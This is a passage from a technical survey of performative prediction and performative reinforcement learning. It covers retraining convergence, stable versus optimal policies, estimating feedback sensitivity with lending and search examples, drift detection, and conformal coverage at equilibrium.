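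The theory so far doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is usually not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) treats the data as a response to the model's predictions, so the loss needs to be strongly convex only in the prediction, which holds for squared error. But the distribution map must satisfy a stricter form of sensitivity, measured by the χ² divergence between the data distributions that two models produce. This divergence is infinite if one model produces cases that could never occur under the other. Convergence to a stable classifier also requires the average of any two prediction functions in the model class to be in the class too. Networks of a fixed size generally don't have this property. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues guarantee only that retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of a stable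 classifier, assuming each round finds the best network for its data.

A lender also never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which the population does not respond to the model and everyone repays. Nine tenths of applicants have x = −1 and the rest have x = 1. The model estimates the chance of repayment from θx, with θ between 0 and B, so a higher θ raises the estimate for one group and lowers it for the other. On the full data the best θ is 0. But a lender that deploys any positive θ accepts only applicants with x = 1, sees them all repay, and refits to θ = B, as it does in every later round. The model then looks stable to the lender, although θ = B is as far as the range allows from the true stable model, θ = 0. The paper proposes a worst-case loss for rejected applicants,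 based on bounds on their chance of repaying. This keeps retraining within a known distance of the true stable model, though it may never settle.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on records of 18,357 borrowers from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The model was a logistic regression on ten features. Simulated applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used and how many open credit lines and real estate loans they had. Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against a penalty that rose with the square of the change. The best response moves these features from x to x − εθ, so the sensitivity of the map equals ε. These changes didn't affect whether anyone defaulted. The simulation used the whole dataset in every round, which removed sampling noise.

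Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with two features, both open to manipulation, retraining settled near the optimal model at a small ε and oscillated at a large one. The penalty in the loss set γ at about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the tested values, only ε = 0.01 met this condition.

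Gradient descent gives clearer evidence that the conditions are stricter than necessary. It too converged at small ε and diverged at large ε, yet none of the tested values satisfied its theoretical condition. Another run used ε = 80, at which a coefficient of 0.1 would lead applicants to shift a feature by eight standard deviations, which few real borrowers could manage. The simulation therefore supports the qualitative pattern, but a lender can't use it to estimate its own ε.

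### How far a stable model can be from an optimal one

Suppose the loss changes by at most L_z when a data point moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model θ_PS and every optimal model θ_PO then satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

To see why, let r be the distance between the stable and optimal models. On the data caused by the stable model, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss at least γr²/2 higher than the stable model's. But the optimal model's loss on the data it causes is no higher than the stable model's loss on the data that model causes. The optimal model's loss must therefore differ by at least γr²/2 between the two distributions. Sensitivity limits this difference to L_zεr, so r is at most 2L_zε/γ.

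For the biased coin with μ = ε = 0.2 and θ between 0 and ½, L_z is 1 and γ is 2. The bound on the distance between the stable and optimal models is 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.083. With μ = 0 and ε = 0.8, the bound rises to 0.8, which is wider than the whole range of θ and so places no restriction on where the two models lie. In that case they are at opposite ends of the range.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the gap in performance between stable and optimal models can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the outcome is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The only stable model is θ = 0, unless ρ = 1, where ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is above ½, the coefficient is negative and the stable model θ = 0 has the highest risk of any model. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and θ between −10 and 10, the stable model has a risk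 of 0 and the optimal models at ±10 have a risk of −30. Retraining still converges to the stable model because ρ = 0.8 is below 1, and it covers 99% of the distance in 21 rounds.

More generally, Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex when ρ is at most ½ and a condition called mixture dominance holds. Under this condition, any fixed model's loss on the data caused by deploying a weighted average of two models is no higher than its loss on the same weighted mix of the data that the two cause separately. An operator can then search for the optimal model with standard convex methods, although each trial still requires a deployment or a model of how the data respond.

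## Stable policies in reinforcement learning

A bank that sets credit limits and grants payment holidays month by month can change its outcomes in two ways. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that grants more holidays puts more borrowers on holiday but does not change the probability that a borrower on holiday resumes paying. If borrowers learn that holidays are easy to get, however, some may save less for bad months, which would lower that probability.

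*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) models this second effect. Deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π), a Markov decision process with transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π. The states, actions and distribution of starting states are the same for every policy. Let V(π,π′) be the expected return of policy π′ in M(π). A policy π is stable if no π′ has V(π,π′) greater than V(π,π), and optimal if no π′ has V(π′,π′) greater than V(π,π).

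In an ordinary process, deploying a policy doesn't change which policy is best, so the target of retraining stays fixed. The bank can also reweight old episodes by their action probabilities alone, because the transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out. They no longer cancel in M(π), where the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy.

Mandal and colleagues use a process with a single state to show that stable and optimal policies can differ. A policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. We set ε to 0.2 and the discount factor g to 0.9, so an endless episode counts as H = 1/(1 − g) = 10 steps. Whenever θ is above 0, b has a higher reward than a, and retraining switches to b alone. At θ = 0 both actions have a reward of ½, so always taking b is stable, with a return of 5. The optimal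 policy has θ = 0.25, which lowers the reward for a to 0.45 but raises the reward for b to 0.55, giving a return of 5.25.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The expected return is generally not a concave function of the action probabilities, which makes it awkward to analyse. Mandal and colleagues instead describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s,a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The optimal policy above has an occupancy measure of 2.5 for a and 7.5 for b. For fixed rewards, the expected return is linear in d. It is the sum of d(s,a)r(s,a) over states and actions, which for this policy is 2.5 × 0.45 + 7.5 × 0.55 = 5.25.

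An occupancy measure has to be consistent with the transition probabilities. The visits to each state must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere:

Σₐ d(s,a) = p₀(s) + g Σ_{s′,a} d(s′,a)P(s′,a,s),

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states. Maximizing the return subject to these equations, with no d(s,a) below zero, is a linear program. To turn its solution into a policy, one divides d(s,a) by the total number of visits to s. In a state with no visits, the policy picks an action uniformly at random.

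A stable occupancy measure solves the linear program defined by the rewards and transitions that it causes. Mandal and colleagues prove that one exists if the environment responds smoothly, meaning that for any two occupancy measures d and d′,

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖,

with finite ε_r and ε_p and ordinary Euclidean distances. In the one-state example, ε_p is 0 and ε_r is 0.02.

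Mandal (2026) notes in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that these conditions are hard to verify. They can also fail when other agents respond to the policy, because a small change in the policy can flip those agents' best response. The paper instead studies mixtures of policies, with separate local and global notions of stability.

### Why retraining needs a regularizer

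Retraining may fail to find a stable policy even when one exists. A linear program has a solution at a corner of its feasible set, and a slight change in rewards can move the solution to a different corner. In the one-state example, both actions give the same reward at θ = 0, so refitting may return any policy, including one that always chooses a. The next refit goes back to b.

Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a quadratic penalty. In round t they maximize

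Σ d(s,a)r_t(s,a) − (λ/2)‖d‖²

subject to the same equations, with the rewards r_t and transitions P_t that the last policy caused. The penalty favours spreading visits over many states and actions, and it makes the best d change gradually as the rewards change. In the one-state example, each round replaces θ with ½ − 0.02θ/λ, or with 0 if that number is negative. With λ = 0.04, retraining moves θ from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and it converges to ⅓. With λ = 0.01, θ alternates between 0.5 and 0. Convergence from any starting policy requires a λ above 0.02.

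For a general environment with S states, Mandal and colleagues prove convergence if

λ > 12S^{3/2}H⁴(2ε_r + 5Sε_p).

The occupancy measure is within δ of the stable one after 2 ln(2H/δ)/(1 − q) rounds, where q is the right-hand side divided by λ. With λ at twice the minimum, H = 10 and δ = 0.1, this takes 22 rounds.

The proof of contraction by ρ for prediction models assumed a fixed set of allowed parameters, but here a change in P_t also changes which occupancy measures are possible. Mandal and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each state's equation. The set of allowed multipliers is the same in every round, and the quadratic penalty makes the dual strongly convex. They show that retraining brings the optimal multipliers closer together, then translate this result back into occupancy measures.

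The condition on λ can be extremely conservative. For the one-state example, it requires λ above 4,800, which is 240,000 times the value needed.

### What the regularizer costs

Retraining with the penalty reaches a policy that is stable for the penalized objective, but another policy may earn a higher return in the same environment. The visits add up to H, so the penalty lies between 0 and λH²/2, and no other policy can improve on the stable policy's return by more than λH²/2. In the one-state example with λ = 0.04, this bound is 2 and the actual gain is 0.44.

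| Policy | θ | Reward for a | Reward for b | Return | Best return in the same environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 5.25 | 5.50 |
| Regularized, λ = 0.04 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.567 | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| Regularized, λ = 4,800 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

The policy with λ = 0.04 earns more reward than the stable policy only because the penalty happens to push θ in the direction that increases the rewards. At λ = 4,800 the penalty outweighs the rewards, and the policy chooses each action with probability close to 1/2.

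If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed H, so the bound λH²/2 is informative only when λ is below 2/H. For 64 states and H = 10, the convergence theorem allows such a small λ only if 2ε_r + 320ε_p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. At the smallest λ the theorem allows, Mandal and colleagues bound the possible gain by a multiple of S^{3/2}(ε_r + Sε_p)H⁶, which grows 64-fold when H doubles. They also bound the shortfall from the optimal policy's return, and both bounds go to zero as the sensitivities ε_r and ε_p do.

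All this assumes that the operator knows the new environment exactly after each deployment. With a finite sample, the operator sees only the states and actions that the deployed policy reaches. Mandal and colleagues therefore require the deployed policy to visit every state and action that the best policy for the current environment would visit, and not too much less often. A bank that never grants payment holidays can't learn from its own records how borrowers would use them. The required sample size grows like 1/δ⁴, where δ is the error, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

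### The grid-world experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid in which several agents steer one actor from a start cell to a goal. The learner proposes a direction at each step, and the other agents can override it by majority vote. The penalty for entering a cell is 0.01 for most cells, 0.02 for some, and 0.5 for hazard cells. An agent that intervenes receives another penalty of 0.05. After each retraining, the other agents adjust to the learner's new policy, so the learner faces different transitions and rewards.

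A sharpness parameter controls how strongly the other agents favour the actions that look best to them. When this parameter was 200, a small change in the learner's policy could reverse those agents' choices, and retraining with λ = 1 failed to converge. With the parameter at 10, retraining converged only when λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased. Mandal and colleagues also tried taking one gradient step per round instead of fully refitting. Small steps converged, most quickly when the step size was near 1/λ, but large steps diverged.

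They then gave the learner sampled episodes instead of full knowledge of the environment, and repeated each run with 20 random seeds. With more episodes, the learner got closer to the stable policy but kept fluctuating around it.

The experiments ran for 1,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9. The convergence plots show how much the occupancy measure changed between rounds, which indicates whether retraining settled but not how good the final policy was. At λ = 1 the penalty can be as large as 50, while ten steps through ordinary cells reduce the reward by only 0.1, so retraining could settle on a policy that loses more reward than necessary on the way to the goal.

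### Environments that respond gradually

M(π) is the environment after everyone has adjusted to π, but borrowers may take months to notice a new policy. In an example from *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025), applicants' mean credit score moves part of the way each round towards a level set by the bank's approval rate. A bank that chose its policy for the initial scores earned less on average than one that accounted for how scores would change in response.

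*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models environments whose transitions and rewards in each round depend on the current policy and on the previous round's transitions and rewards. Let ι measure the immediate response to a change in policy, and let m < 1 measure how much of the previous environment carries over. If the operator keeps the policy π in place, the environment converges to a limit, M(π). With m = 0.9, the distance to M(π) takes 22 rounds to fall to 10% of its initial value.

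Slow adjustment can make a strong response look weak at first. The immediate response ι carries over to the next round as mι, then m²ι, and so on, so the total effect can be as large as ι/(1 − m). With m = 0.9, the first round after an update may show only a tenth of the final effect.

Rank and colleagues compare three retraining schedules:

- Ordinary retraining updates the policy every round.
- Delayed retraining keeps each policy for k rounds and then uses data from the last of them.
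- Mixed delayed retraining also waits k rounds but uses data from all of them, with more weight on recent rounds.

Waiting between retrainings reduces their number but can increase the total number of rounds. For m = 0.9, H = 10, δ = 0.1 and 256 combinations of state and action, the bound is 125 updates for ordinary retraining and 6 for delayed retraining when the environment is known exactly. If each of the 6 updates follows a wait of 44 rounds, the delayed schedule takes 264 rounds. Delayed retraining also needs less regularization when the immediate response is weak, because the λ in its theorem is proportional to ι.

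The mixed schedule suits an operator who gets little data per round. In a variant of the grid-world with 1,000 episodes per round, Rank and colleagues set k to 3 and drew about 30%, 33% and 37% of the training data from the three successive rounds. Over 20 trials, this schedule converged fastest both when the second agent replaced half of its old behaviour each round and when it replaced only 15%. It retrained a third as often as the ordinary schedule, though each retraining used more data. Because the true stable policy was unknown, Rank and colleagues measured convergence by the distance to the average of each run's last ten occupancy measures.

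### Large state spaces and corrupted records

The bounds above grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a bank that describes borrowers by dozens of continuous variables. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in D known features of the state and action, so their sample sizes depend on D instead of S. For a process with a separate feature for each state-action pair, their condition on λ is also weaker than the original by a factor of S^{3/2}H³. But the sensitivity of the transitions must lie below a fixed limit, however large λ is.

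Some records may also be wrong or fraudulent, and a single false reward can distort an average by any amount if it is large enough. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) allow an adversary to alter a fixed share of the records. For each component of the gradient with respect to d, they find the median, discard the values furthest from it and average the rest. Retraining then comes close to a stable policy. The part of the error due to corruption grows with the square root of the altered share, so cutting that share from 4% to 1% halves this part. In tests on an 8×8 grid with 1% of records altered, larger false rewards made retraining with ordinary averaging oscillate more but barely affected the robust version.

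### Searching for the optimal policy

Retraining can move away from the optimal policy because it treats the current rewards as fixed. Suppose θ is 0.2 in the one-state example. Action a gives a reward of 0.46 and b gives 0.54, so unregularized retraining reduces θ to 0. But the operator should increase θ, because a policy with θ = 0.25 would earn 5.25 in the environment it produces, while one with θ = 0.15 would earn 5.21.

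Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, make comparisons of this kind. Their method perturbs the current policy in random directions, estimates each perturbed policy's return in the environment that it causes, and infers which direction increases the return. It then moves the policy part of the way in that direction. They prove that this reaches the optimal policy to any chosen precision under three main conditions:

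- Transitions and rewards, and their derivatives, change smoothly with the policy.
- Every policy visits every state with at least some fixed frequency.
- An added reward for random behaviour is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response.

The optimum is therefore the policy that maximises the return plus this added reward, which favours more random policies than the return alone would. In their simulation, the method beat repeated retraining both with and without the added reward. The number of evaluations grows roughly like 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the allowed shortfall, so ten times the precision takes about 10,000 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation needs its own deployment, or a simulator that reproduces the population's response, so the method is impractical for a bank that waits years for defaults.

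Basu and colleagues instead calculate the direction from a formula that adds two terms to the ordinary policy gradient, one for the policy's effect on transitions and one for its effect on rewards. The ordinary gradient increases the probability of actions that do better than average. At θ = 0.2 in the one-state example, the ordinary term is −0.08 per step and the reward term is +0.12. Their sum, +0.04, correctly points towards a higher θ. To use the formula, an operator must know how transitions and rewards change with the policy, and can't learn this from the data of a single deployment.

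Their convergence guarantee is much weaker than Chen and Huang's. For a particular family of transitions and rewards, it allows a permanent shortfall of order RH, where R is the largest possible size of a reward. Returns can range only from −RH to RH, so a policy could meet this guarantee and still be far from optimal.

The experimental results are better. In a grid-world with 20 random seeds and 1,000 rounds, the method reached an average return of about 18, or 11 when the policy was also rewarded for randomness. Ordinary retraining stayed near 0, and the mixed delayed schedule of Rank and colleagues did not improve notably. But the new method's policy was still changing at the end, while ordinary retraining had settled almost completely.

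## Estimating how strongly a policy moves its outcomes

Data collected under one policy put no limit on how much outcomes could change under another. Two banks could have identical loan records under their current model, yet when both switch to the same new model, defaults could double at one bank and stay the same at the other. A guarantee for a policy that nobody has deployed therefore needs an assumption about how far outcomes can move, usually a bound on sensitivity. If the sensitivity in total variation is L, an update of size r lowers coverage by at most Lr. With L = 0.3 and r = 0.05, coverage falls by at most 1.5 percentage points.

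The guarantee fails if the assumed L is too small, and the intervals are wider than necessary if it is too large. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* treats L as known in its proofs and advises operators to estimate it before deployment, for example from pilots. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that a distribution map can be obtained either by deploying several models and recording the data that result from each, or by assuming a mathematical model of the response. An operator usually needs both, because an experiment measures the effects of only the policies it tries, and extending the result to other policies requires a model.

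### Deriving L for a lender

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* includes a simple lending model. Applicants have credit scores X between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to everyone whose score is at least θ. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant later keeps up with debt payments. Without a loan, an applicant with score x has probability g₀(x) of keeping up. A loan changes that probability by λ, which is negative if the extra debt makes payments harder.

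1. Raising the cutoff from θ to θ′ changes the decision only for applicants with scores between the two.
2. For these applicants, the probability that Y = 1 changes by |λ|. For everyone else it stays the same.
3. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore |λ| times the share of applicants with scores between θ and θ′.
4. If the density of scores is at most B, this share is at most B|θ − θ′|. The distance is then at most |λ|B|θ − θ′|, so L = |λ|B.

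If a loan lowers the probability of keeping up by 10 percentage points and the density is at most 3, L is 0.3. Raising the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.65 then changes the decision for at most 15% of applicants and moves the distribution by at most 0.015.

The formula requires an outcome that exists for rejected applicants too, such as whether they fall behind on any debt. If the data also record the loan decision, |λ| in the formula is replaced by 1, because the decision changes for every applicant between the cutoffs.

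The formula also leaves out applicants who change their features to get a better score. In the paper's model, an applicant whose true feature is x gains θx′ by reporting x′ and loses c(x′ − x)², so the best move is θ/(2c). The paper takes L to be the rate at which applicants move as θ changes, which is 1/(2c), but that rate is a sensitivity in Wasserstein-1 distance. Multiplying by a density again converts it to total variation. Here the multiplier is the feature's density at its peak, provided that the density has only one peak. If the feature is normal with standard deviation 1 among both good and bad payers, the peak is about 0.4. With c = 2, the rate is 1/4, so L in total variation is about 0.4/4 = 0.1.

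### L depends on the units

If a bank's scores are tightly clustered, with a density of up to 20, and its λ has a magnitude of 0.1, its L is 2. Converting the same scores to a scale from 300 to 850 lowers L to 0.0036, although no borrower behaves differently. The table shows the effect of raising the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.61 under three ways of measuring the distance between cutoffs.

| Measure of distance | L | Size of the update | Largest loss of coverage |
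|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 2 points |
| Score from 300 to 850 | 0.0036 | 5.5 | 2 points |
| Share of applicants whose decision changes | 0.1 | At most 0.2 | 2 points |

The bound Lr is the same in every row, but you can't tell from L alone whether feedback is strong. The last measure is the most informative here. It shows that no change of cutoff can lower this bank's coverage by more than 10 points, since the share of changed decisions can't exceed 1.

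Whether L = 1 is a critical value therefore depends on the metric. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* proves its impossibility result with a model whose parameter is a predicted probability, using squared loss. Refitting sets the parameter equal to the actual probability, so in this case L equals ρ, the factor by which retraining shrinks distances. Rescaling the parameters can change L but not ρ, because the changes in ε, β and γ cancel. An L of 0.0036 on a bank's 300–850 scale thus does not show that retraining will converge.

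### When a cutoff makes the distribution jump

A cutoff makes the population's distribution jump only if a tiny change in the model reverses many decisions at once. Suppose the model sorts applicants into a few groups, and 5% of applicants score exactly 0.6. Raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.6001 rejects all of them. With |λ| = 0.1, this moves the distribution by at least 0.005. An even smaller increase would do the same, so no finite L works on the score scale.

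Evenly spread features don't always prevent this. If the bank approves everyone for whom θx is positive, changing θ from −0.001 to 0.001 reverses every decision.

One remedy is to replace the cutoff with a lottery in which the probability of approval rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a band of scores of width w. Moving the band by r changes anyone's probability of approval by at most r/w, so L is at most |λ|/w for any distribution of scores. With |λ| = 0.1 and w = 0.2, this bound is 0.5. The lottery also helps the bank estimate λ, because within the band chance decides which applicants with the same score get loans.

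### Randomized pilots

Suppose a bank lends to a random half of 4,800 applicants near its cutoff. Of those with a loan, 80% keep up with their debts, compared with 90% of those without. The estimated λ is −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to −0.08. The bank should use the larger magnitude, 0.12, in its bound, which gives L = 0.36 if the density is at most 3. A value chosen this way still understates the size of the effect in about 2.5% of samples, and the final guarantee has to allow for that.

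In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how strongly a search engine's ranking affects what people click. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that took about 40 milliseconds to rearrange search results at random before the page appeared. Over five months, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after data cleaning, almost all on Google.

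In Google's own order, users clicked the first result 43% of the time. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share of clicks fell to 24%. Swapping it with the third result reduced its share by 27 percentage points. In searches that normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total, a lower position combined with ads and boxes reduced the first result's clicks by 66% compared with a page without them.

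These effects are large enough to substantially weaken a coverage guarantee calibrated on old data. Clicking a particular result is a single event, so the 19-point fall means that the total variation distance between the two click distributions is at least 0.19. For a set of results calibrated to contain the user's click 90% of the time, the general bound could guarantee at most 71% coverage after the swap. Whichever result the extension placed first got the most clicks on average, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the tested rankings as close to performatively stable. Several rankings can therefore each look right on the data they produce, even when feedback is strong.

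The volunteers were a convenience sample, and the analysis assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not affect behaviour in the next. That assumption is plausible for occasional swaps that users don't notice. But if Google made its results worse for everyone, people might learn to scroll further or leave, and the experiment can't measure that. A lending pilot has a similar problem, because applicants won't learn to game a model that scores only a few of them, and a short pilot misses any slow adjustment.

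### Why pilots give only a lower bound

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use their results to bound *performative power*, the largest average change in outcomes that a platform could cause by choosing from a given set of actions. The effect of any tested action is a lower bound on performative power, because an untested action might have a larger effect. A lower bound is enough for an antitrust investigator to show that a platform has at least a certain amount of power, but a coverage guarantee requires an upper bound.

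The same problem arises with L. Suppose |λ| is 0.1 and the density of scores is 10 between 0.64 and 0.66 and 1 elsewhere between 0.60 and 0.70. A bank that tries cutoffs of 0.60 and 0.70 changes the decision for 28% of applicants and moves the distribution by 0.028. Dividing by the distance between the cutoffs, 0.1, gives an estimated L of 0.28. But moving the cutoff from 0.64 to 0.66 would move the distribution by 0.02 over a distance of 0.02, so the true L is at least 1. More borrowers in each pilot would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 1.

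In the lending model, the bank can avoid this error by looking for clusters in the scores of its current applicants, without deploying anything. The bank still has to assume that λ is no larger at scores where it has never run a pilot.

### Natural experiments at cutoffs

An operator can sometimes estimate an effect from existing records, because cases just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike but are treated differently. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) applies this idea to an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Showing an ad in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of 21% over a base rate of about 0.023. The absolute change is the one that matters for coverage. It means the total variation distance is at least 0.0048, or about half a percentage point, far below the 19 points for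 ordinary search results.

The Wisconsin school system offers a test of predictions about people. Its Dropout Early Warning System estimates each student's probability of graduating on time, with an error margin of about 0.03 either way for most students. The system labels a student high risk if the whole range lies below 0.785, moderate risk if the range contains 0.785, and low risk if the whole range lies above it. The state recommends that schools attend to high-risk students first.

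*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) draws on data for about 215,000 students with known graduation outcomes. The study compared students within 0.01 of a boundary between labels, in districts that used the system. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimate for a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Doubling the width of the comparison window halved the first estimate to 2.4 points.

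Farina and Perdomo cite this study as evidence that the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff, but its data are also consistent with no jump. The study separately tested whether the predictions influenced graduation at all. If they did, adding the system's past predictions to the student records should have improved a new model's accuracy, but it made no detectable difference. That test works only if past predictions varied for reasons unrelated to the students' features, and there may have been too little of that variation.

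Even an inconclusive estimate can give a useful upper limit. The comparison at the high-risk boundary used 1,888 students. About two thirds of districts regularly used the system, and larger districts used it more, so these students probably came from a population of at least 140,000. This puts the density of scores near the boundary at no more than about 0.67. Multiplying that by the upper confidence limit of 0.116 gives an L of about 0.08. Moving the high-risk boundary by 0.05 would then change the distribution of graduation outcomes by at most 0.4 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the effect and the density are no larger further from the boundary, and that labelling more students doesn't reduce the help each one gets.

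### Telling performative drift from other drift

Outcomes can also change after an update for reasons unrelated to it. Suppose a bank introduces a new model and its default rate rises from 8% to 11% within a year. If a random tenth of applicants stayed under the old model and their rate rose to 10%, the new model accounts for one of the three percentage points. The comparison works because outside causes, such as a recession, affect both groups.

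Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test for operators who don't know whether their predictions affect the data at all. It temporarily replaces the model with arbitrary predictions:

1. Divide the range of a feature into regions, and predict class 1 and class 0 in alternate regions.
2. After a fixed number of cases, swap the two predictions, and keep swapping at the same interval.
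3. Within each interval, measure whether cases of a given class become more or less common where the prediction for them is correct, and where it is wrong.
4. Use a rank test to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

Drift from other causes should not follow the swaps, so a consistent difference suggests that the predictions are causing it. The table gives detection rates from 50 simulated streams of 100,000 cases for each setting. Strength is how much a matching prediction changes the weight of the case's group. That weight determines how often similar cases appear.

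| Strength of feedback | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Only one class responds to predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The test reliably finds strong feedback but can't distinguish the weakest feedback from none. Across all the experiments, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they set the significance level at 1%, so a detection is weaker evidence than a p-value below 0.01 would normally be. The test still worked when there were sudden outside changes, unless they came more often than the swaps. A slow drift can still produce a wrong result if a cluster of cases moves from one region to the next between swaps.

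ADWIN, a standard drift detector, also detected performative drift at all but the lowest strength when paired with a model that caused it. But ADWIN responds to outside drift in the same way, so it can't distinguish the two. Another detector, DDM, monitors for rising error rates and detected no drift, because self-fulfilling predictions can make a model more accurate.

The checkerboard test became less sensitive when an ordinary model handled some of the cases, as that model's feedback pushed the data towards a stable state. Near a stable model there may be no drift left to detect, even if L is large. The test also failed on credit card records in which only 0.172% of cases were fraud. Its largest practical drawback is that it requires deliberately wrong predictions, which a bank or hospital could rarely justify. No one has tried it on real data with known performative drift, because no such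 dataset exists.

Hospitals often want to know whether a risk model has become outdated, but doctors treat the patients it flags and so change the outcomes. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain that monitoring only untreated patients can cause false alarms. These patients mostly have low predicted risk, and who goes untreated changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. Feng and colleagues show that a test can still be valid if it tracks the model's performance given patients' features instead of its overall performance. This requires either that the recorded features account for any link between treatment decisions and what would have happened without treatment, or that the bias from selecting untreated patients stays constant over time. They used the method to detect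 when a risk model's calibration deteriorated during the COVID-19 pandemic.

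## Coverage at the stable point

An operator who has an upper limit on L, and knows roughly how far retraining still has to go, can guarantee coverage for the stable model before reaching it. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, by Ahmed Mahrous and Roberto Di Pietro (2026), works out this guarantee and its cost in data. They aim for equilibrium coverage. If f* is a performatively stable model, the prediction set C(X) should satisfy

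P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, with (X, Y) drawn from D(f*).

They measure sensitivity in total variation, with a constant L such that TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L·d(f, g) for any two models f and g, where d is a chosen distance between models.

Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that the possibility of guaranteeing equilibrium coverage changes sharply at L = 1. They say that coverage is possible when L < 1 but takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would without feedback, and that no method can guarantee it with informative sets when L ≥ 1. Their theorem on coverage near the stable model is sound and useful, but their claims about L = 1 need several corrections.

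### The transfer theorem

Suppose retraining has reached a model f̂ at distance δ from the stable model f*, and the operator calibrates on fresh outcomes from D(f̂). By the transfer theorem, the resulting set has coverage of at least 1 − α − Lδ at the stable point. The proof uses the earlier bound for stale data. Fresh calibration gives coverage of at least 1 − α under D(f̂), and replacing D(f̂) with D(f*) lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is at most Lδ.

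Mahrous and Di Pietro state the theorem for L below 1, but the proof works for any L.

Coverage is already at least 1 − α under the model in use. The loss Lδ affects only someone who needs today's interval to hold for outcomes that f* would cause. A regulator might need this when approving a system that the operator will keep retraining. An operator who later deploys f* can recalibrate.

In the earlier example with normal outcomes, the mean is 1 + θ/2, the stable model is θ = 2 and L is about 0.2. The table shows how often a freshly calibrated 90% interval for each deployed model would contain outcomes caused by the stable model.

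| Deployed θ | Distance δ | Coverage while deployed | Coverage at the stable point | Guarantee from Lδ | Guarantee from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 79.7% | 70% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 87.0% | 80% | 86% |
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 90% | 89.2% | 85% | 89% |
| 2 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The operator doesn't know the remaining distance δ but can bound it by sρ/(1 − ρ), where s is the size of the last update. Here ρ is ½ and the update from 1.5 to 1.75 has size 0.25, so δ is at most 0.25 and coverage falls by at most five percentage points. Calibrating at 95% under θ = 1.75 therefore guarantees 90% coverage at the stable point. This increases the half-width from 1.658 to 1.975, and the actual coverage at the stable point is 94.5%.

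The guarantee from Lδ is conservative because it allows for changes in the data that don't affect coverage. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that the loss of coverage depends only on how the distribution of the scores changes. If applicants change a feature that the model ignores, and their outcomes stay the same, coverage is unaffected even though the data distribution changes. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) tightens such bounds further by comparing the probabilities of intervals only, instead of all possible events.

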